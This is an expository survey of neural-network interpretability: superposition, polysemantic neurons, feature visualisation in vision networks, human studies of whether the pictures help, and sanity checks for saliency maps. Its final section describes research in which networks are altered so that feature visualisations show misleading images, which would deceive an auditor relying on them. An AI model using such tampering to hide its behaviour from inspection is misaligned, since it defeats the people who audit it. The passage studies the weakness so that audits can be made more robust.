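Training may not make a layer store all the features it could hold. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, although nothing distinguished the two groups. Networks above a critical width stored all of them. This width grows roughly in proportion to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the total number of features and *E* is the average number present. By that formula, doubling the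 total from 10,000 to 20,000 would require a layer only about 13% wider, while doubling the average number present from 50 to 100 would require one about 74% wider.

These results are about storing features, but a network also has to compute new features from stored ones, such as "dog's head" from "snout" and "floppy ear". Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition. But Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute any task in the family needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. The number of directions that fit into a layer therefore overstates how many features the network can work with.

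### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The toy model shows that superposition can happen and can lower the loss, but it doesn't show that superposition is what makes a particular neuron in a large network polysemantic. The model's features are invented and independent, and its only task is to copy them. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

Neurons can also appear polysemantic for other reasons. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular directions away from the axes is enough to cause polysemanticity, as in the edge-and-colour example. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that some neurons in language models only look polysemantic because the inputs that excite them share a word with several meanings.

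In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how, using a model that resembles the toy model but has no biases and adds a penalty on the absolute values of the activations to the loss. Each feature starts with random weights to all the neurons. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, while the rest of the loss enlarges weights in proportion to their size. Usually only the largest weight remains, so the feature ends up on a single neuron.

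Two features sometimes have their largest weight on the same neuron. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training moves at least one of them off that neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the interference and both features stay on the neuron. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of sharing a neuron and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs, so about *n*²/(4*m*) neurons should become polysemantic. For 256 features, that is 64 out of 256 neurons, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula.

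The result depends on the training data, in which two features never occurred together. A reader commenting on the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes did. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption mattered, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The penalty is also uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues found that random noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

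How to fix the problem depends on its cause. If superposition is responsible, one neuron per feature would be enough in principle. Accidental sharing can persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features, but a change in training might remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests splitting a neuron into two copies, adding a little noise to each and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy keeps one of the features. The paper leaves open whether anyone could tell the two causes apart by examining a trained network.

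### Compressing a layer with known features

Researchers who look for features in an ordinary language model, for example with a sparse autoencoder, have no list of correct features to check their results against. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, that comes closer to providing one. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but at each step only the eight largest activations pass to the rest of the network, which pushes neurons to specialise.

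To check whether the neurons had specialised, researchers had another language model describe what activated each of 100 neurons, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% expected from guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the middle layer's outputs. The copy was good but imperfect, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. For each of the 8,192 original neurons, they averaged the new layer's activations over the inputs where that neuron was active. About 20 of the 1,024 new neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical new neuron responded to.

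The second figure largely follows from the first, since there are eight original neurons for each new one and 8 × 20 = 160. The figure of 20 is more informative because it means that compression did not spread each feature evenly over the whole layer.

One of the new neurons, number 310, combined four unrelated original neurons. The first responded to the word "own" and promoted words for body parts, the second responded to "they" and promoted verbs, the third responded to "together" and promoted "again" and "in", and the fourth responded to "upon" and promoted expressions of time. The new neurons' weights also resembled mixtures of the original neurons' weights. The researchers averaged the original weights according to how much each neuron contributed to a new one. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the new neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

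Original neurons that were often active together tended to map to the same new neurons. The measure favours this result because, when two features appear in the same passages, the averages for both include the same activations. The result may otherwise seem odd, since features that occur together are the ones that interfere.

This is the most direct evidence so far, in a model that processes real sentences, that squeezing many specialised neurons into a smaller layer produces polysemantic ones. It does not show why neurons in ordinary networks are polysemantic, because the small layer was trained only to imitate a larger, sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 8,192 neurons per layer, and the descriptions of its neurons were right only 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary network with 1,024 per layer. Having eight times as many neurons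 therefore made little difference. The wider network may have been storing more than 8,192 features in a layer, but accidents of training could also explain its low score.

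## What pictures of each layer show in vision networks

Korznikov and colleagues needed a second language model to describe what activated their neurons. In a vision network, people can often see for themselves what activates a neuron, because the inputs are pictures and researchers can also turn weights and activations into pictures. Such pictures led to the popular account that early layers detect edges, middle layers eyes and noses, and late layers faces. This account is partly right, but its best-known pictures come from a network whose upper layers were trained only on faces.

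### Why only the first layer is easy to display

First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display each filter as a small picture, with negative weights dark, positive weights bright and zeros grey. Among all patches with the same contrast, this picture is the one that excites the neuron most. If *w* is the list of weights and *x* is the list of pixel values, measured from mid-grey so that dark pixels are negative, the neuron's weighted sum is *w*·*x*. For a fixed contrast, measured as the length of *x* (the square root of the sum of its squared values), this sum is largest when *x* is a positive multiple of *w*.

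The earlier edge filter has columns of −1, 0 and +1. A patch identical to the filter has length √6, or about 2.45, and gives a weighted sum of 6. A patch of the same length with one bright pixel in the right column and zeros elsewhere gives a weighted sum of only 2.45.

This no longer works in the second layer. The eight-layer network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 channels in its first layer, so each second-layer filter has 96 grids of weights. These weights apply to activations instead of pixels.

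A shortcut for picturing what a second-layer neuron responds to is to add up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight to that neuron. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, object that this keeps only the strongest connections and bypasses the activation function *g*. Suppose one first-layer neuron responds to edges that are bright on the right, another has the opposite filter, and a second-layer neuron adds their activations with equal weights. The two filters cancel, so the picture is blank. But ReLU sets only negative activations to zero, so each kind of edge still activates one of the two first-layer neurons, and the second-layer neuron responds to both kinds.

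### Patches that excite a neuron

The simplest method for later layers is to run the network on many images and keep the patches that activate a given neuron most strongly. The patches come from real images, and collecting them takes no mathematics. However, viewers must work out for themselves what the patches have in common, and a handful of top patches may leave out some of what the neuron responds to.

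In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe a channel in the fifth layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The nine image patches that activated the channel most suggested that it responded to dog faces. In a new picture, it also responded to the flowers on a blanket, although none of the nine patches contained flowers.

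### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which part of a patch caused the activation. Their network includes max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region of a channel. They ran the network on an image and recorded the position of each maximum. They then set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one they were studying, and worked backwards to the pixels. At each layer, they put values back at the recorded positions, set negative values to zero, and applied the layer's filters in reverse, which spread each value over the layer below according to the weights.

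The image patches that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the projection almost equals the gradient of the activation, which measures how much the activation would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The two differ only at ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while Zeiler and Fergus's method blocks it wherever the backward signal itself is negative. A projection therefore shows roughly what the activation is sensitive to in one image.

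Much of the picture's sharpness seems to come from the recorded max-pooling positions, which are specific to the input image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) applied the method to a network without max pooling and found no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square over the image and recording the channel's activity at each position. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region the projection had picked out. They also recorded the network's classifications, which did not always depend on the most active channel. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on a dog. Although they showed only three images,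 these establish that a picture of what activates a channel may not explain the network's classification.

### Synthesising an image

Erhan and colleagues dropped the requirement that the image come from a data set. They looked for the image *x* that solves

maximise *a*(*x*), subject to |*x*| = ρ

where *a*(*x*) is the chosen neuron's weighted sum and ρ is a fixed length. The method uses backpropagation as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Starting from random pixels, a computer moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises *a*, rescales the image to length ρ, and repeats until *a* hardly increases. This is gradient ascent, and the resulting picture is a feature visualisation. Without a limit on length the problem would usually have no solution. In the first layer, for instance, doubling the contrast of a patch doubles its weighted sum.

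Erhan and colleagues tested the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They ran it from nine random starting points and were surprised that most runs for a given neuron ended at roughly the same pattern. They also presented each neuron's pattern to the other neurons and found that most patterns were fairly specific to their own neuron. In the third layer, some patterns looked like distorted digits and others like corners. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer agreed, and the researchers doubted that a neuron in a higher layer would have a simple picture once images became large.

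Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless got recognisable pictures from a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They maximised the score *S* that the network's last layer gives to a category, and replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

*S*(*x*) − λ|*x*|²

If *S* were a weighted sum *w*·*x*, the solution would be *x* = *w*/(2λ), which is the filter itself with its contrast set by λ. A deep network has no such formula, so the computer uses gradient ascent, starting from a blank image.

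They maximised a category's score instead of the probability that the network computes from it, because the probability can also rise when other categories' scores fall. For example, if two categories both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. If the second score drops to 0, the first category's probability rises to 88%, although the image looks no more like that category. The pictures were less clear when they maximised the probability.

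### Why the images need regularisation

A limit on length is not enough to produce readable pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that plain gradient ascent on a deep network produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", a noisy image that the neuron responds to strongly. Yosinski and colleagues' network takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Changes to each number that are too small to notice can add up to a large change in an activation.

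The reason the noise consists of such fine patterns is less clear. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first layer, where the five edge filters for the finest patterns had an average activation of 5.4, compared with 90 for the five coarsest. Fine detail would need larger weights in the second layer to have a comparable effect there. Gradient ascent multiplies by those same weights when it calculates how to change the pixels, so it would change fine detail the most. *Feature Visualization* identifies pooling and filters that skip pixels as another likely cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though neither paper treats the question as settled.

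The remedy is regularisation, which here means favouring images that have some of the properties of natural ones. The aim becomes to maximise *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *R* is a penalty on unnatural images. Yosinski and colleagues instead corrected the image as they went:

new *x* = *r*(*x* + η × gradient of *a*)

Here η is the size of the step and *r* is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural. They used four such operations. The first shrinks all the pixel values so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The second blurs the image. The third sets pixels with little contrast to mid-grey, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation.

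They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the images, and kept four combinations. The pictures are therefore readable partly because people chose settings that made them so. But they used the same combination for most of the pictures they published, so the differences between different neurons' pictures must come largely from the network.

Every regulariser has a drawback. According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step instead removes patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixels. The most realistic pictures come from adding a learned model of what photographs look like, but then it is hard to tell which details came from the network under study and which from the added model.

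A synthetic image may also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. For one channel, gradient ascent produced an image of two eyes under downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The channel seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and the real images that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For some other neurons, the method produces a mixture of unrelated subjects, such as cats and cars.

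### Up through one network

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For layers two to five, they showed a random subset of the channels, which guards against choosing only the attractive ones. They projected each channel's nine strongest activations back to pixels and printed the corresponding image patches alongside.

A first-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's network covers 7 by 7 pixels, or 49 of the roughly 50,000 in the image, which is too small an area to show an object. In the similar network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, first-layer filters detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Second-layer channels in Zeiler and Fergus's network respond to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Many third-layer channels respond to textures, such as a mesh, and one responds to printed text.

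Channels in the fourth layer are more closely tied to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs. The projections of the dog faces exaggerate the eyes and noses. The fifth layer has channels that respond to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses, but it also includes the channel that responded to grass.

The same order appears in GoogLeNet, which has a different design. Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article *Feature Visualization* lists edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

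All these labels depend on someone looking at pictures and deciding what they have in common. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation because that person is typically one of the method's inventors. Researchers have since tested the pictures on other people.

Zeiler and Fergus made two measurements that avoid the problem. They shifted, rotated and rescaled five images slightly, and the first layer's activations changed a great deal while the seventh layer's changed much less. This fits the idea that early layers respond to exact details and later layers to more stable features.

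They also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs, a small sample, and compared how the activations changed. Their score is lower when the activations change in the same direction for different dogs. In the fifth layer it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. So the layer represents eyes partly consistently across dogs, although nobody labelled eyes in training. In the seventh layer, the scores for parts of the face (0.068 to 0.069) were close to the score for random parts (0.073).

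The pictures also helped improve a network. When Zeiler and Fergus examined an earlier, record-breaking design, they found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The new network classified images more accurately.

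### Where the sequence from edges to faces comes from

The best-known version of the sequence has three panels, which show edges, then eyes and noses, then whole faces. It comes from *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009). A deep belief network models how probable different images are, rather than classifying them. It learns without labels, one layer at a time, and each new layer learns the patterns in the activations of the layer below.

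Lee and colleagues trained the first layer on photographs of natural scenes. It learned edges, but only with a penalty that kept most neurons inactive, which agrees with the earlier results on sparse coding. When they trained a second layer on the same scenes, many of its neurons responded to contours, corners and angles, but none responded to eyes or noses.

Those came from a different experiment, in which Lee and colleagues kept the first layer and trained two new layers on at most 100 images from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of pictures sorted by object. When the category was faces, the second layer learned parts of faces and the third learned larger combinations of them. When it was cars, elephants or chairs, the layers learned parts of those instead. The upper two layers received only images of faces in the face experiment, so it is not surprising that they represented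 faces. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) add in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* that the face images were aligned with one another, and they count choosing such images as a degree of supervision.

Lee and colleagues measured how well individual features distinguished faces, motorbikes and cars. They used a score that reaches 1 when a feature ranks every picture of the right category above all other pictures. Each row of the table shows a separate network whose upper layers were trained only on the named category.

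| Category | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

A random ranking would score about 0.33 if the three categories were equally common, so edges are little help in identifying the category. The later layers score much higher, but each was trained on only one kind of object.

In a more informative version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the upper layers on unlabelled pictures of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes together. Some second-layer features were specific to one category and others were shared between categories, while the third layer's features were more specific. The network had partly sorted the pictures by object without using labels.

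In another test, they blanked out the left half of new face images. A single pass up through the layers produced little second-layer activity on the blank side. When they also let information flow down from the third layer, the network filled in some of the missing parts. This suggests that the third layer had learned something about how the parts of a face are arranged, though the paper shows only selected examples.

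### Neurons that respond to faces

Le and colleagues tested whether a neuron could come to respond to faces without anyone selecting pictures of faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of small patches sampled from these frames. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights to reconstruct the images while keeping its activations sparse, which took three days on 1,000 machines.

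They then tested the neurons on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed other objects. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, classed an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold, and kept the best result.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
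| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% |

The best neuron misclassified about 6,800 images, while always answering "no face" would misclassify 13,026. Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the test images, so its 81.7% accuracy is somewhat inflated, but they chose the best templates and untrained neurons the same way. The neuron clearly distinguishes faces from other things, but it gets nearly one image in five wrong, so it would make a poor face detector on its own.

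Two further results support calling this a face neuron. The 48 test images that activated it most strongly, and an image synthesised by Erhan and colleagues' method, all looked like faces. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which the standard detector had found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, below that of the best template, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. Other neurons reached about 75% on cat faces and 77% on human bodies, compared with 64.8% again for always answering "no".

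Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responded to faces in a network trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 labeled categories do not include faces, although many of its photographs contain people. The researchers built a program that displays every channel's activations live, and moved about in front of a webcam. Channel 151 in the fifth layer responded to their faces, and kept responding when the size, pose or lighting changed. The nine training image patches that activated it most were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions.

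The researchers suggest that the network learned to detect faces because faces help it identify its actual categories. That is plausible, but they only observed the channel's responses and did not switch it off to test its effect. They also found channels for text, flowers and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers. They were surprised that single channels corresponded to such recognisable things, though they note that not all of them did.

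### Shape or texture

The pictures do not establish that a network recognises a cat by putting together its ears, eyes and outline, although the sequence from edges to objects suggests it. A network could add up the evidence from fur, an ear and an eye without checking that they are in the right places, and the pictures of its channels might look much the same. A response to texture can also easily be mistaken for a response to shape, as with the channel that appeared to respond to dogs' heads but turned out to respond to fur.

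*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin. A network that answered "elephant" instead of "cat" was following texture rather than shape. The study also collected about 49,000 responses from 97 people. It concluded that the networks relied too much on texture and too little on overall shape. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photographs with altered textures, made networks rely more on shape and cope better with distorted images.

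This conflict shows which cue determines the network's answer, but not how much the network relies on each. A network that uses both cues but gives texture slightly more weight would answer "elephant" every time, just like a network that ignores shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed the conflict and measured how much people and networks depended on shape, texture and colour by suppressing each in the images. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (the shape of small parts of an object) and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two studies disagree about texture, but both are compatible with a network that makes little use of an object's overall shape. Local shape also fits the fourth-layer channels for dog faces and birds' legs better than texture alone does.

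The reliance on local shape was much weaker in networks trained with modern methods and in newer designs, such as the convolutional network ConvNeXt and vision transformers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in every layer. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, while those for medical images depended more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

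## Experiments on whether the pictures can be trusted

A picture can look meaningful without helping anyone predict what a neuron will do. The nine dog faces that Yosinski and colleagues collected for one channel, for instance, gave no hint that it would also respond to flowers. Experimenters have therefore tested how well people can predict a network's activations on new images with the help of such pictures. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

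explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters because people can sometimes guess well without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels in GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Beside them were nine reference images that produced high activation in the channel and nine that produced low activation. The reference images were either synthetic, made by gradient ascent, or photographs from ImageNet.

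The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

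The second experiment also compared experts with lay people and found no significant difference. Results were similar for channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations and channels drawn at random, which eases the worry that published pictures are unrepresentative.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network treats ordinary images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but it doesn't mean that synthetic images contain less information about the neuron in general. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could, so both scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

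### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to isolate the cause of a neuron's response better than photographs do. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two the neuron responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

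The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, with results from 50 people for each kind of reference image. The researchers also calculated how well two simple rules would do without any reference images.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without reference images | 60% |
| People with synthetic images | 67% |
| People with photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
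| Rule: cover the patch with less contrast | 63% |

Synthetic images therefore had a utility of about seven percentage points, no more than photographs, and were only four points better than a rule that ignores the channel. Carelessness among the crowd workers is an unlikely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher. However, the squares were all the same size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited everyone's score.

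*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with 174 people and newer visualisations, including a method called MACO. The type of visualisation significantly affected accuracy, so better pictures may help. But the experiment used neurons in the output layer, each of which stands for a named category, and the task may be harder with hidden neurons.

### Larger and newer networks

If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, larger networks might have clearer neurons because they have more of them to represent their features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people did the two-photograph task, which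 covered 767 units in total.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was designed almost a decade earlier. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers tested both.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme photographs in the collection. These images still activate a channel more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Most of what people had learned from the reference images therefore applied only to the very strongest responses, which are a small part of what a neuron does when the network runs.

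### Answers by elimination

A participant can also pass the two-photograph test by working out what a neuron does not respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which contain little information about what excites it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

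This affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 scored higher than the vision transformer in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer is further above its new baseline, by 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. The finding that photographs are more helpful than synthetic images is less affected. Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which removes the clue about what the neuron ignores. People still scored higher with photographs, 73% to 64%.

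Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people had to produce an answer instead of ruling out a wrong one. In the first, people saw pictures of a feature and clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in words. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set). The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers.

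On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of two networks trained on labelled categories scored 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Networks with higher accuracy on standard vision tasks did not have more interpretable features, which agrees with the 2023 result despite the different task and features.

The best predictor of the clicking score was how concentrated a feature's response was within an image (rank correlation 0.91). That correlation was calculated from six networks, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable relationship of this kind when they compared individual neurons.

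People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, yet its features scored lowest on the clicking task. Ratings of how clear a picture looks are therefore weaker evidence than predictions. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, four people and two AI models rated images for 100 features from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The paper's new method got the best ratings, but these don't show whether its images would also help anyone predict a feature's response.

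### Scores without human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. Its score correlates well with the human results and, according to an online supplement, reproduces the human ranking of the networks. The researchers also checked its predictions in a new experiment with people.

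*Complete or Sparse* (2026) has since applied the score beyond vision networks, to language models and to 168 biological neurons recorded in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Because the score imitates answers to the two-photograph task, it probably shares that task's weaknesses, including the advantage from elimination.

Automated measures also need to be checked against people, because some plausible ones disagree with them. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, used three explanation methods to decide which pixels of an image to hide. Human annotators' accuracy clearly depended on the method, but a neural network's accuracy on the same images gave no clear ranking of the methods.

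### Heat maps of important pixels

The experiments so far concern what a neuron responds to in general. A heat map, or saliency map, is instead an attempt to explain one output for one image. It colours each pixel according to an estimate of how much that pixel mattered. If *S* is the network's score for "bird" and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, two simple estimates use the gradient, which is the score's sensitivity to that pixel:

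gradient: ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

gradient times input: *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

Other methods change the calculation to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation blocks the backward signal at a ReLU if the neuron's input or the signal itself is negative. GradCAM multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero.

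In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recalculated the map after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same cannot explain how the trained network recognised one.

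The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Gradient times input was more misleading. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

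The formula explains why the outline survives. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, *x*ᵢ is 0 for every background pixel, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is. The map therefore always has the shape of the digit, and a viewer may take this as a sign that the network was responding to the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces maps much like those of guided backpropagation. They traced the similarity to the structure of convolutional layers. In a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter everywhere, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up, each pixel away from the border affects nine neurons. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active neurons among those nine. In a uniform region, the pattern of active neurons is the same around every pixel,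 so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that highlights edges.

Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images of digits, but guided backpropagation's maps still highlighted most of the digit, much as they would for a network trained on the correct labels.

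### Disputes about the randomisation test

Several later methods pass the test. *SUNY* (2023), *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each report that their maps change considerably as the weights become random. Passing rules out one kind of failure, but the test is easy to pass. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would pass, because its pattern would change with the weights.

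Other researchers have criticised the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task. It used artificial images that contained more than one object, and the researchers knew which object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps based on unmodified gradients do respond to randomised weights, but suggests that random weights may also make the gradients noisier. If so, part of the change in a map could come from noise rather than from the loss of what the network had learned.

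The test with known objects is more informative in one respect, because it checks whether a map is correct and not just whether it changes. But its images are much simpler than photographs, and nobody has a correct map for an ordinary photograph to compare with. Guided backpropagation can therefore highlight the right object in a simple scene and still be unsafe for finding faults in a network, because its map may look just as convincing when the weights are meaningless.

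### Networks altered to mislead

Feature visualisations can fail more completely. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a doughnut. They started with an existing feather neuron *F* and doughnut neuron *D*, and added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant *k*, the following formulas have the same effect as their circuit:

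*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Suppose *k* is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives *F* = 8. Since *E* is 1, *B* is 0 and *C* is 8, so the new neuron *A* outputs 8, the same as *F*. During gradient ascent *E* is 0, which makes *C* 0 and leaves *A* equal to *D*, so the procedure changes the image to excite the doughnut neuron. The classifier can easily tell photographs from the images made during gradient ascent, because gradient ascent starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

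When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in GoogLeNet's last layer, each neuron's visualisation became that of a different category, but the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component with a bias too negative for any photograph to switch it on. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 channels ended up with nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

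Both methods require access to the weights, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that such attacks may rarely be plausible. The risk is greatest when a company supplies a network to an outside auditor who relies on these pictures. For networks that nobody has tampered with, they show only that a visualisation can be unrelated to a neuron's ordinary behaviour.

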